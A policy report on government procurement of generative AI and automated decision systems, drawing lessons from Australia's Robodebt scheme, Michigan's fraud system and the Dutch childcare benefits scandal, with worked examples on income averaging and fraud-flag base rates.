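# Preventing Harmful Failures When Governments Buy Generative AI for Public Administration

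## Automated decisions, generative AI and how governments buy them

Tax and benefits agencies have used software for decades. Some of it only stores records and sends out payments, but an automated decision system makes, or largely settles, an official decision about a person, such as whether a claim succeeds, how much a family owes or whose tax return an official will examine. An error in such a system can affect a great many people before anyone notices. In Michigan, nearly 40,000 people were falsely accused of unemployment fraud, as Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues note in *Governing with AI*, a policy brief on public administration.

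The same kinds of agencies are now buying generative AI, which produces new text or other content. Most of these products use a large language model, which generates text in response to a written request, or prompt. The agency rarely builds the model itself and instead buys from a vendor, which may build on another company's model. Procurement begins when the agency defines a need, continues through tender and contract, and ends when the agency stops using the product.

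UK public bodies awarded 521 AI contracts worth £1.17 billion in 2025, double the previous year's spending, according to *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) by the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that advises governments on purchasing. The total covers AI of every type.

### Three kinds of system

The oldest automated decision systems apply fixed rules that people write in advance. For example, a rule might stop a payment if the claimant's monthly income exceeds a limit. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone with access to the rule can read it. These properties don't protect people if the rule itself is bad. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used simple arithmetic to turn averaged annual income into welfare debts.

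A statistical risk score uses past cases to estimate how likely something is in a new one. A welfare office might score every housing claim for the chance that it contains an error and pass the highest-scoring two per cent to investigators. The score measures how closely a claim resembles earlier cases and contains no evidence of what the claimant did, a distinction that mattered a good deal in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Tax authorities use such models heavily. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that Austria's finance ministry ran 6.5 million tax and customs cases through its predictive analytics centre in 2023 and collected about €185 million more as a result. That figure does not measure how many honest taxpayers the models flagged.

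A generative model produces text, such as a whole letter explaining to a claimant why her payment fell. The range of possible outputs is unlimited, so the range of possible errors is too. The letter may give the wrong amount, the right amount for the wrong reason, or a right of appeal that does not exist.

Agencies often use these systems in sequence. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, machine-learning models pick out anomalies in tax returns, and a comparison with other data then identifies returns with a high risk of identity theft or fraud. The agency is now piloting a generative tool for the next step, as Bracken (2026) reported in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. The tool would read and summarise what the taxpayer sends in, "build a case" and pass it to an employee to decide.

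### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Many current models also generate pages of intermediate reasoning or run a search before they answer, which catches many mistakes.

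The picking step usually involves chance. Suppose that after the words "You must appeal within", a model gives "30" a probability of 90 per cent and spreads the rest over other numbers. If the software picks at random according to those probabilities, about one claimant in ten will read a different deadline. The operator can set the software always to pick the most likely token, which removes most of the variation, but if that token is wrong, everyone gets the wrong deadline. Answers also change with the wording of the question and what the user typed earlier, and when the vendor replaces the model with a newer one.

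Invented content, or hallucination, comes from the same process. A model trained on thousands of legal citations can fluently produce text in the form of a citation, whether or not a real one fits. The risk is highest where the training text was sparse or is now out of date, as is the case for much of benefits law, with its local rules, rare exceptions and rates that change every April. Small error rates also add up. If a letter states five facts and each is right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, roughly one letter in ten contains a mistake.

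The usual remedy for a public chatbot's errors is retrieval. The vendor splits the agency's official web pages into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the user's question in the same way, fetches the closest passages and puts them into the prompt with an instruction to answer from them. This makes it much easier to keep answers up to date, since the agency can correct a page without retraining the model. But the search may fetch the rule for couples when a single parent is asking, or a rule without the exception two paragraphs below it. The official page may also be out of date. And the model can still add a sentence that none of the passages supports, with a link to a real government page underneath.

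### What agencies buy, and for which job

In 2026 the products fall into four rough groups.

- Tools for the public, mainly chatbots. America.gov, a portal to US federal services that opened in September, runs on Google's Gemini model. Kelly (2026), in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*, gives the aim as faster access to services for 100 million people; that is the company's ambition and no measure of results.
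- Drafting and summarising tools. The UK government has a tool called Consult that sorts responses to public consultations and another, Minute, that transcribes meetings. Civil servants built them in-house, though Consult has run on an OpenAI model, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*.
- Caseworker assistants, which answer an official's questions about a rule or a file, for instance which documents are missing from a disability claim.
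- Agents, which are models with permission to act in other software: open a case, request a document, update a record. Google Cloud announced one line of these in *Google Public Sector Launches Gemini for Government Services* (2026), which federal, state and local governments can so far use only in preview.

Most of the examples governments publicise of AI's benefits involve office work. The US agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes bought a chatbot that cut the time to create a ticket from 20 minutes to one, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk "expensive failures" without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. The OECD found that governments still favour older techniques over generative AI. It also reports that 58 per cent of the nearly 1,500 public-sector AI uses in a European Commission collection were still being planned, developed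 or piloted.

The same product can advise, draft or decide, and its role matters more to the person affected than its name. A system advises when it gives information that someone else may act on. It drafts when it prepares text that an official then adopts as the agency's own. It decides when its output takes effect without an official forming a separate view.

Advice can cause harm even when it doesn't formally change anyone's entitlement. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that wrong answers from the IRS's chat tools could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns, and taxpayers sign those returns themselves. The IRS would have trouble knowing how often this happens. Its inspector general found the data on chatbot performance unreliable, according to Bramwell (2026) in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*.

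Software that only drafts documents can still influence decisions. Jim Clifford, the IRS director who described the fraud pilot, said that "making judgments" would always stay with a human, Bracken reports. But the employee will judge a case that the software has assembled, and a summary that leaves out a receipt can affect the outcome before the employee begins. In Peru, a drafting system cut the time courts need to write protection orders for victims of domestic violence from three hours to 40 seconds, the OECD reports. That speed matters a great deal to someone in danger, but it also means that a case now gets little attention beyond the time the judge spends checking the draft.

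A system meant to advise officials can in effect make the decision. Régis and colleagues write that Spanish police followed the risk score of a system for gender-based violence in 95 per cent of cases. Such a high rate of agreement makes it hard to describe the score as one input among several, though it does not prove blind deference, since the score may often be right.

### The stages of a purchase

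A textbook procurement has nine stages. Their order and the legal details vary (a pilot may come before the main award, for example), but the cost of changing course rises in much the same way everywhere as the procurement proceeds.

| Stage | What happens | What it costs to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The agency describes a problem and asks whether software should solve it | Almost nothing |
| Market research | Officials talk to vendors and other agencies and watch demonstrations | Staff time |
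| Tender | The agency publishes requirements; vendors bid | Staff time and some goodwill |
| Evaluation | Officials score the bids and can test products on the agency's own tasks | Low, since the agency can usually reject every bid |
| Award | The agency signs the contract | Whatever the contract charges for leaving |
| Pilot | A small group uses the system on a limited set of cases | Low if the contract covers only the pilot |
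| Acceptance | The agency confirms that the system meets the contract, and pays | Moderate; often the last chance to refuse payment |
| Operation | Staff and the public rely on the system | High: backlogs, retraining, past decisions to correct |
| Renewal or exit | The agency extends, runs a new tender or leaves | Depends on whether its data and records can move |

An agency can withdraw cheaply only before it signs the contract, or during a pilot if it has bought nothing beyond the pilot. Unfortunately, officials know least before signing. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that many of the risks of AI only show up during contract implementation. In *Hacks for better AI procurement*, it advises agencies to buy just enough to get started, such as a pilot or a piece of research, before committing to a final product with a large budget. Chile's national digital agency similarly uses an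 internal "sandbox", a closed environment where it checks vendors' claims before full deployment.

### Purchases that go around the tender

*Ways to buy AI*, from the Open Contracting Partnership, describes three routes: buying a finished product off the shelf, customising an existing system, or commissioning a new one. Buying off the shelf is the most common, and a central body increasingly buys for every department at once. The department that will use the tool on real cases often runs no tender for it, and three further developments have made that more likely.

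Price is the most visible factor. Since 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates for US federal agencies, has signed a series of deals under the name OneGov. In one of them, Google charged $0.47 per agency for a year of Gemini. Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that the offer had been extended a second time, to 28 February 2027. By contrast, the OECD puts ordinary enterprise licences at $30 to $100 per user per month, and estimates that a trial on the scale of Australia's, with 7,600 staff over six months, would cost about $1.37 million in licences alone. Somebody has to justify a bill of that size, whereas a charge of 47 cents gives no budget holder a reason to ask what the tool is for. Purchasing rules also generally require competition only above a certain value.

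The low prices do not last. OpenAI's federal deal has moved to consumption-based charges through 2028, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). Anthropic first offered its Claude models at $1 per user, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). It then replaced that offer with a 40 per cent discount on usage and no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Agencies may therefore face their first substantial spending decision at renewal, after staff have spent a year building their routines around the tool. Even so, the General Services Administration credits AI tools with $1.4 billion in savings, though a discount saves money only if the agency would otherwise have paid. A cheap year with no minimum commitment could also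 serve as a long pilot, provided someone measures the results.

AI features can also arrive inside software the agency already has. No tender takes place because, on paper, the agency is buying nothing new. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* warn that vendors increasingly build AI into other products or add it to systems already in use. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, calls this "AI creep" in *GenAI in the public sector*.

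Staff can also open a public chatbot in a browser, which Sanchez-Graells calls "shadow AI". *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (Open Contracting Partnership, 2025) cites polling in which over 60 per cent of public servants had experimented with AI but only 35 per cent had received any guidance. The Irish government's guidelines, updated in May 2025, recommend blocking generative tools by default and allowing access only for an approved business case. A Dutch ministry has taken a similar position on tools the government has no contract for. Sanchez-Graells welcomes both positions but concedes they will be difficult to enforce.

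### Readiness and skills

The Open Contracting Partnership held conversations and group sessions with more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. According to *Why we wrote this guidance*, they asked for plain-language help on what to look for, better cooperation between purchasing, project and technology teams, and organisations that are ready to use what they buy. The research also found the side doors described above and a split in responsibility, where a central IT team holds the licence while each agency works out for itself what to do with the tool. Interviews like these cannot show how common a problem is, and people who talk to a procurement charity probably care about procurement more than most. Still, *Insights on AI adoption* concludes that procurement now has only a limited role in how AI enters government, and this is easier to believe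 because it is an awkward finding for an organisation devoted to better purchasing.

The OECD identifies skills gaps as the most common obstacle. It cites a British audit in which 70 per cent of government bodies named skills as a barrier, and a 2024 survey of 2,000 Australian public servants in which 92 per cent said they had received no training on AI. It also reports that only one in five US state chief information officers was even slightly confident that their technology staff had the expertise generative AI requires. These figures are about two years old, and a trade union ran the Australian survey. The Australian government has since opened a training module to all its staff.

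The mechanism behind the numbers should stay accurate for longer than the numbers themselves. An agency without in-house expertise cannot fully understand what vendors are offering or judge whether the price is fair. It hires contractors, who can cost three to four times as much per person as employees, and its own capacity shrinks further. The OECD also has the opposite complaint, that governments often treat nearly every AI project as high-risk and require too much paperwork for harmless ones. An agency can have both problems if a meeting transcriber waits months for approval while a feature that summarises claimants' files arrives in a software update without review.

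Large agencies can also fall short in managing AI risk. The IRS has hundreds of AI uses and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to Cohn (2026) in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*. Its inspector general also found inconsistencies in how the agency tracks data quality checks for high-impact models, according to Bracken (2026) in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

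### The argument from past failures

Those who think buyers of language models can learn from scandals about rules and risk scores rely on an argument with three premises.

1. The harm in earlier cases came mainly from institutional faults. Agencies acted without clear legal authority, treated a flag as proof, gave people no usable reasons, or ignored warnings. The software carried out and multiplied choices that officials had made. Someone who rejects this premise would have to show that better technology alone would have prevented most of the damage.

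2. Those faults persist in current purchasing. Supporters point to the skills gaps, to vendors' control over information and contract terms, and to tools that arrive without a tender. A critic could answer that governments have since passed laws, hired specialists and written guidance, and that the old cases describe agencies that no longer exist in that form.

3. Generative AI does not remove the faults. A more capable model can write a clearer letter, but it cannot supply a missing legal power or an appeal body with time to hear the case. Régis and colleagues go further and hold that AI mostly amplifies what is already there. The opposing view is that a good model could repair some of the faults directly, for example by finding the evidence in a claimant's favour that an overworked official would have missed.

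If all three premises hold, an agency that buys a better model and changes nothing else should expect the old failures to return.

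## Whether an automated system applies the law

People who argue from past failures say the harm came mainly from institutional faults, and Robodebt is the best-documented case for testing this claim. Australia's government used simple software to demand money from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis, and the software worked largely as its designers intended.

An agency has legal authority for an automated decision if a statute permits the agency to make that decision and the software applies the test in the statute. Suppose a law lets an agency recover overpaid benefits and bases entitlement on a person's income in each fortnight. Software that uses yearly income applies a different test from the one in the law, even though the agency has the power to recover overpayments.

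Testers usually check whether software follows its specification. If the specification departs from the statute, the system can pass every such test and still produce an unlawful decision each time it runs.

### How averaging creates a debt

The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) describes a procedure that ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which ran Australia's benefit payments, took a person's pay from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported at the time. Anyone who did not adequately explain a difference then owed a debt, which the government could collect by cutting later benefits or taking a tax refund.

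Suppose a woman spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no pay, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. She reports everything honestly. Suppose also that recipients keep the full benefit up to A$100 of income a fortnight and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar above that. She earns A$26,000 over the year, which the department averages to A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Income the system uses | Income per fortnight on benefit | Benefit reduction per fortnight | Debt over 13 fortnights |
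|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | A$0 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Averaged | A$1,000 | (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 | A$450 × 13 = A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, even though the tax record and the arithmetic are both correct. The mistake is counting one twenty-sixth of her yearly pay as her income for a fortnight when she had none.

In a similar real case, a former student quoted in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a study benefit for the other six. The department averaged the student's wages over the whole year. Uneven pay is also common among the people most likely to need benefits. The article cites official statistics from 2014 showing that around 53 per cent of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

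Averaging gives the right answer for someone on steady wages, but the debt could still be invalid. If a man earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it, an averaged debt of A$450 a fortnight would be exactly right. Under the declarations in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), however, a debt was invalid if the government relied solely on averaging and had no other evidence that the person probably earned a constant fortnightly amount. The latest settlement has a category for people who owed at least as much as the government had taken, according to officials' recalculations without averaging.

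### From a savings plan to Cabinet

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, traced how the plan became policy. The plan's official aim was to recover overpaid benefits, and the government badly wanted the savings. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister in December 2014, presented himself as a "welfare cop". The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching incomes.

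The idea came from Human Services. In June 2014 an internal minute stated that legislation was no barrier and cited section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act. The two officials who relied on that section were not lawyers. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), this reading was a complete misunderstanding. The section allows a form of averaging, but only in circumstances it specifies.

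Social Services, the department responsible for the legislation, asked its own lawyers, who advised in late 2014 that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In its own analysis that year, Human Services found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount officials calculated by hand. That figure does not measure how large the differences were, but nobody who saw it should have believed that averaging was a harmless shortcut.

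In February 2015, Morrison signed a briefing stating that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was needed. The draft left out averaging and included an assurance that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Royal Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. It rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice.

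The lawyers therefore checked the proposal when it was easiest to change, before the government had approved or built anything, and their advice was correct. The check failed because officials could rewrite the proposal and send it to Cabinet without the advice attached.

### Four years of warnings

Before the scheme, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the person's income had been regular. Robodebt dropped that safeguard and used averaging when recipients did not respond. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60 per cent did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than had been assumed in the budget process. Officials drafted a briefing on these results for the head of the department, then decided not to send it. An online system took over much of the work in July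 2016.

By January 2017 the scheme had been running for eighteen months, and Human Services had not obtained any legal advice, internal or external, on averaging as the scheme used it. Amid intense public criticism, the minister restored a manual step, requiring an official to act before the system calculated an averaged debt. This slowed the process but did not change its legal basis, and averaging still contributed to roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debts over the following financial years.

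The Attorney-General's Department recounts a series of occasions on which the scheme could have ended.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, asked about the legal basis for averaging | Social Services first withheld its 2014 advice, then sent it with a false explanation that Human Services had adjusted the process |
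| March 2017 | The Administrative Appeals Tribunal decided that averaging gave too little evidence for a debt | Human Services did not appeal, and kept averaging other people's income |
| July 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks questioned the scheme's legality at a conference | The department's chief lawyer sent its head a summary that evening, and nobody sought outside advice |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion on averaging | Social Services paid the bill and never had the opinion finalised |
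| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave an opinion on averaging | The minister learned of it five weeks later |

The tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department went on using the same method on everyone else.

Two women took the question to the Federal Court, Madeleine Masterton in February 2019 and Deanna Amato that June. The department recalculated Masterton's debt within days of her claim, and the Royal Commission found that the government tried to avoid a ruling in both cases. In October 2019 the government's own barristers advised that it had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. On 19 November the minister announced that averaging alone would no longer support a debt. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission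 into the Robodebt Scheme*, the court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. The scheme closed completely in June 2020.

### What it cost, and who answered for it

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and in 2021 the court approved a further A$112 million to settle a class action.

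That settlement rested on incomplete evidence. The judge who approved it wrote that there was little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He added that one should usually assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants. Their lawyers used the documents to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of an act and the harm it was likely to cause.

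In June 2026 Beach set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a new agreement worth up to A$548.5 million in addition to the first settlement. Up to A$475 million of this is compensation. Most people from whom the government took money can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving a loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The agreement also covers people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. Beach considered the case for misfeasance stronger from 2017, but the parties settled, so no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

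*Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, a 2026 article from SBS News, reports that about 125,000 people registered for the settlement and puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. That total is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so much of it is money the government never had a right to.

The compensation has not all been paid. The court projected that fixed payments would go out by February 2027 and individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028. However, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that victims would receive their money before the end of 2026. Parliament passed the bill protecting the payments, also in September (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that funded part of the litigation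 has gone to the appeals court over its A$35 million share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

Consequences for individuals have been limited. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its conclusions in 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers while the Cabinet submission was being prepared in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four did not engage in corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions are not admissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence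 was too weak.

It also made no recommendations, because the government had already reformed the budget process and the way agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Those reforms address the particular deceptions it found, but not whether other programmes are lawful. In October 2026 the government resumed cancelling jobseekers' payments under its Targeted Compliance Framework, while welfare groups warned of unresolved legal concerns (The Point, *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*, 2026).

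### Tracing an output to a provision

Traceability is the link from each output of a system to the legal provision that supports it. For the woman in the worked example, a complete trace would have four steps:

1. Her income in a given fortnight, with the evidence for it and the provision that defines income.
2. The reduction that this income causes, with the provision that sets the free area and the rate.
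3. The difference between what she received and what she was entitled to.
4. The provision that turns an overpayment into a debt, which in Australia is section 1223 of the Social Security Act.

Robodebt fails at the first step. An official filling in that line for her would have had to write "A$1,000" beside a law that depends on what she earned in that fortnight, with only a yearly total as evidence. The debt would have no basis even if every later step were correct.

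A trace requires somebody to read the cited provision and confirm that the version that applied at the time covers the case at hand. A citation alone is not enough, since the 2014 minute cited a real section of the right Act and was still wrong.

Language models make it harder to check whether a system applies the law. Nobody can reliably identify the training text behind a given sentence. Retrieval lets the agency see which passages went into the prompt, but not whether any of them supports what the model wrote. A model can also explain its answer convincingly by citing a provision that played no part in producing that answer.

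A subtler problem is that a model can lose a legal distinction when it paraphrases a statute in plain English. Legal tests often depend on distinctions that ordinary language blurs, so the paraphrase can be wrong without being obviously false. The officials behind Robodebt made the same mistake without a language model. They told the Royal Commission that they saw no conflict with the requirement to use fortnightly amounts because averaging produced a "notional fortnightly income", a phrase that sounds close to the statute but means something else.

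An automated system can also misapply the law because its source material is wrong. If Human Services had bought a caseworker assistant in 2018 and connected it to the department's own documents, the software would have found legal advice from 2017 defending averaging, instructions treating it as a last resort, and a briefing that called the scheme's legal basis "sound". Its answers could all have matched these sources and still been wrong. An agency that checks the tool's answers against the same guidance will give it a high score despite such errors.

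A capable current model, given the Act and asked directly whether averaging complies with it, might well notice the problem. Asking would be a useful and inexpensive addition to legal review. But the department got into difficulty in 2015 despite having enough people who could read the statute.

### Fixed rules for the decision, a model for the words

An agency can write the legal rules in ordinary software and use the model only to read and draft text. Lawyers and programmers together turn each provision of the statute into code, label it with its section number and write test cases with known answers. The model reads a claimant's payslips and proposes an income figure for each fortnight, which the claimant or an official confirms. Fixed code then calculates the entitlement. The model drafts the letter, but the amount, the legal provision and the deadline come directly from the calculation,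 and the model cannot alter them.

This lets a lawyer or tribunal inspect how every figure was calculated. It also means that when Parliament changes a rate, the agency changes one rule and can check the result.

Errors can still enter before and after the code calculates the amount. A model given a yearly pay summary instead of payslips might fill all 26 fortnights with the same number, which would repeat Robodebt's income averaging without anyone having chosen it. The final letter may also state the correct amount but give a false reason for it. The confirmation step and the letter therefore need as much attention as the code.

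This approach costs more than handing the whole task to a model, and it suits some laws better than others. An income test is easy to encode, but a "reasonable excuse" for missing an appointment is hard to encode, and a programmer who reduces it to a list of accepted excuses has changed the law. For low-stakes work, such as pointing people to the right form, encoding all the rules probably takes more effort than the task justifies. Fixed code does not guarantee legality, since the unlawful Robodebt scheme ran on it, but it keeps a legal error in one place, where anyone with access can find it.

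### A well-written unlawful letter

Suppose Human Services had used a generative tool to draft its debt letters, and each letter had explained the averaged calculation in clear, courteous English, with the correct name, dates and phone number. Suppose the agency had then run the checks a careful buyer would run today.

- A hallucination check compares each statement with the file. The tax figure is real and the debt matches the formula, so the letters pass.
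- A consistency check feeds in the same facts many times. The amount never changes.
- User testing shows that people understand what the department wants from them and how to pay.
- Security and privacy reviews find no leak.
- An official compares a sample of letters with the department's manual. They follow it exactly.

Outcome figures would not help much either. Human Services reported that about 80 per cent of the initial letters it sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt, and critics called the remaining 20 per cent an error rate, but neither figure measures how many of the debts were lawful.

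An accuracy test might catch the fault, depending on where its correct answers come from. If the testers take them from the department's formula, the system scores 100 per cent. If they calculate each entitlement by hand from actual fortnightly income, most of the averaged debts will look wrong, as they did in the department's analysis in 2014. But those testers must first do the legal work of establishing what the statute measures. Even then, the test would pass the averaged debt of the man on steady undeclared wages, because the amount is right even though the debt has no lawful basis.

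Only a legal check stops every letter. This means identifying the provision that allows the agency to treat a share of someone's yearly pay, without other evidence, as income in a particular fortnight. If there is none, the agency should abandon the purchase while it is still describing its need. Better-written letters would probably have made matters worse, since more people would have believed them and paid.

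Robodebt also shows that a legal check must be binding, and several of the Royal Commission's recommendations are meant to make it so. Under them, each new policy proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law, and the legal advice should go to Cabinet with the proposal. If a department decides to leave legal advice in draft, it should record its reasons within three months. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

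The lawyer also needs some independence from the project. The Royal Commission found that the in-house legal teams of both departments were "compromised" (reported in Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). An agency buying a generative system could ask for written advice from a lawyer outside the team that will benefit from the system, and make awarding the contract conditional on that advice. If the vendor or the agency later changes what the system does, the lawyer should consider the question again.

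### When the law is unclear

Someone might object that this asks too much. Statutes are often ambiguous, lawyers disagree, and officials misapply the law without any help from software.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman has described a separate problem with how Australia's benefits agency divided people's income between fortnights under section 1073B of the Social Security Act, a provision in force from 2003 to December 2020. People began complaining about delayed reviews around March 2021. The agency did not tell the Ombudsman's office that an unresolved legal question was causing the delays, and did not offer a briefing until January 2023. Refusing to buy an automated system would not have prevented any of this. An agency comparing new software with its existing practice should check that both are legal.

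Robodebt supports the objection less than it may seem to. The lawyers hedged their 2014 advice with the words "may not", and Beach accepts that the illegality might not have been clear in March 2015, but he has no doubt that it was clear by 2017. An honest official with a hedged opinion could have asked for a firmer one, at trivial cost compared with the more than a billion dollars the scheme was meant to raise.

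Some legal questions stay open even after good advice. An agency can then ask Parliament to amend the law, bring a test case, leave the disputed cases to officials, or adopt the reading that costs claimants least until a court decides. Automating with conventional software has one advantage here, because the agency must choose a single reading. If it publishes that reading, as the Royal Commission recommended for business rules and algorithms, one challenge can settle the point for everyone. A language model that applies the statute directly lacks this advantage, because its reading of an unclear phrase is not written down and may differ from one claimant to the next.

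## Fraud flags and the burden of proof

An agency that applies the right legal test must still prove the facts of each case. Fraud detection software makes it tempting to skip that step, because producing a list of suspects takes officials much less time than proving a case against them.

A flag is a reason to look at a case, such as a high risk score or a tip from a neighbour. A finding is a fact about a particular person that the agency has established with evidence, for example that a father claimed for childcare his son never attended. A sanction is a consequence, such as a fine, a demand for repayment, a stopped payment, or an entry on a list that other offices consult. An agency should make a finding before it imposes a sanction. People get hurt when an agency treats a flag as a finding, as Michigan did with its unemployment fraud system, MiDAS.

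An agency that accuses someone of fraud normally has to prove it, but a person who claims a benefit normally has to show that she qualifies. An agency can therefore avoid proving fraud by stopping the payment, asking for documents and recovering everything it has paid if any are missing. The claimant then has to clear herself of a suspicion that nobody has explained to her. Stopping the payment penalizes a family with a childcare bill due on Friday, even though officials may think of it as a precaution.

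### What a flag is worth

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1 per cent of them commit fraud. A system flags 80 per cent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| No fraud | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged people, about 14 per cent, are guilty. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than correctly flagging a large share of the fraudsters. In general, if *b* is the share of claimants who commit fraud, *s* the share of fraudsters the system flags and *f* the share of honest claimants it flags, the guilty share of the flagged group is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

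The vendor of this system could truthfully advertise that it classifies almost 95 per cent of claimants correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99 per cent correctly. The vendor could also demonstrate the same software on a sample in which half the cases are fraudulent, where 94 per cent of the people flagged would be guilty. A buyer therefore needs to ask how common fraud was in the test data. Among real claimants, the system would have to flag no more than about 0.8 per cent of honest people for even half of those flagged to be guilty.

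A second check helps less than one might expect. Suppose an investigator confirms 95 per cent of the guilty cases and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the innocent ones. The agency would then call 760 guilty people and about 248 innocent people fraudsters, so roughly a quarter of those it accused would have done nothing wrong. This calculation assumes that the investigator's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, which is optimistic if both rely on the same file.

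### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays parents part of the cost of formal childcare, and about 583,000 households received this benefit in 2020. A branch of the tax authority, here called the benefits office, pays in advance and checks afterwards, so it often has to ask for money back. From 2011 politicians pressed it to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

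*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the best technical account of what the office did next. From 2013 the office used a risk classification model, which it trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard gave points for each of several dozen indicators. The model scored every application each month, and officials manually checked the 100 with the highest scores. Those officials could not see which indicators had produced a score, but they could hold up the payment and ask the parent for evidence.

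One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013, and the scorecards confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. On the May 2018 scorecard, the indicator's values for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were nine points apart. The office's director said that not being Dutch raised an applicant's risk score but could not make it high without other indicators. The model counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch.

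For foreign parents, entitlement depends on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It used nationality instead, although a less intrusive method was available. The data protection authority therefore found the practice unlawful and discriminatory. By then, the office had already removed the nationality indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. If it had still helped, it would presumably have stayed in the model.

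The office also used nationality outside the model. In July 2013 an official ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to look for sudden rises. In one email, a staff member proposed comparing the figures for two years to see if anything looked odd. In two fraud investigations, staff requested the details of every applicant with a particular nationality. When the data protection authority first asked about this in 2017, the tax authority replied that it did not hold dual nationality data on Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality. The director conceded in 2019 that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. A fine of €2.75 million followed in 2021, as Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports.

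The tax authority also kept a fraud blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, until early 2020. It put about 270,000 people on the list without telling them. An entry could record only a suspicion, yet officials could consult it years later when the same person asked for something else. The data protection authority imposed a separate €3.7 million fine for the list in 2022.

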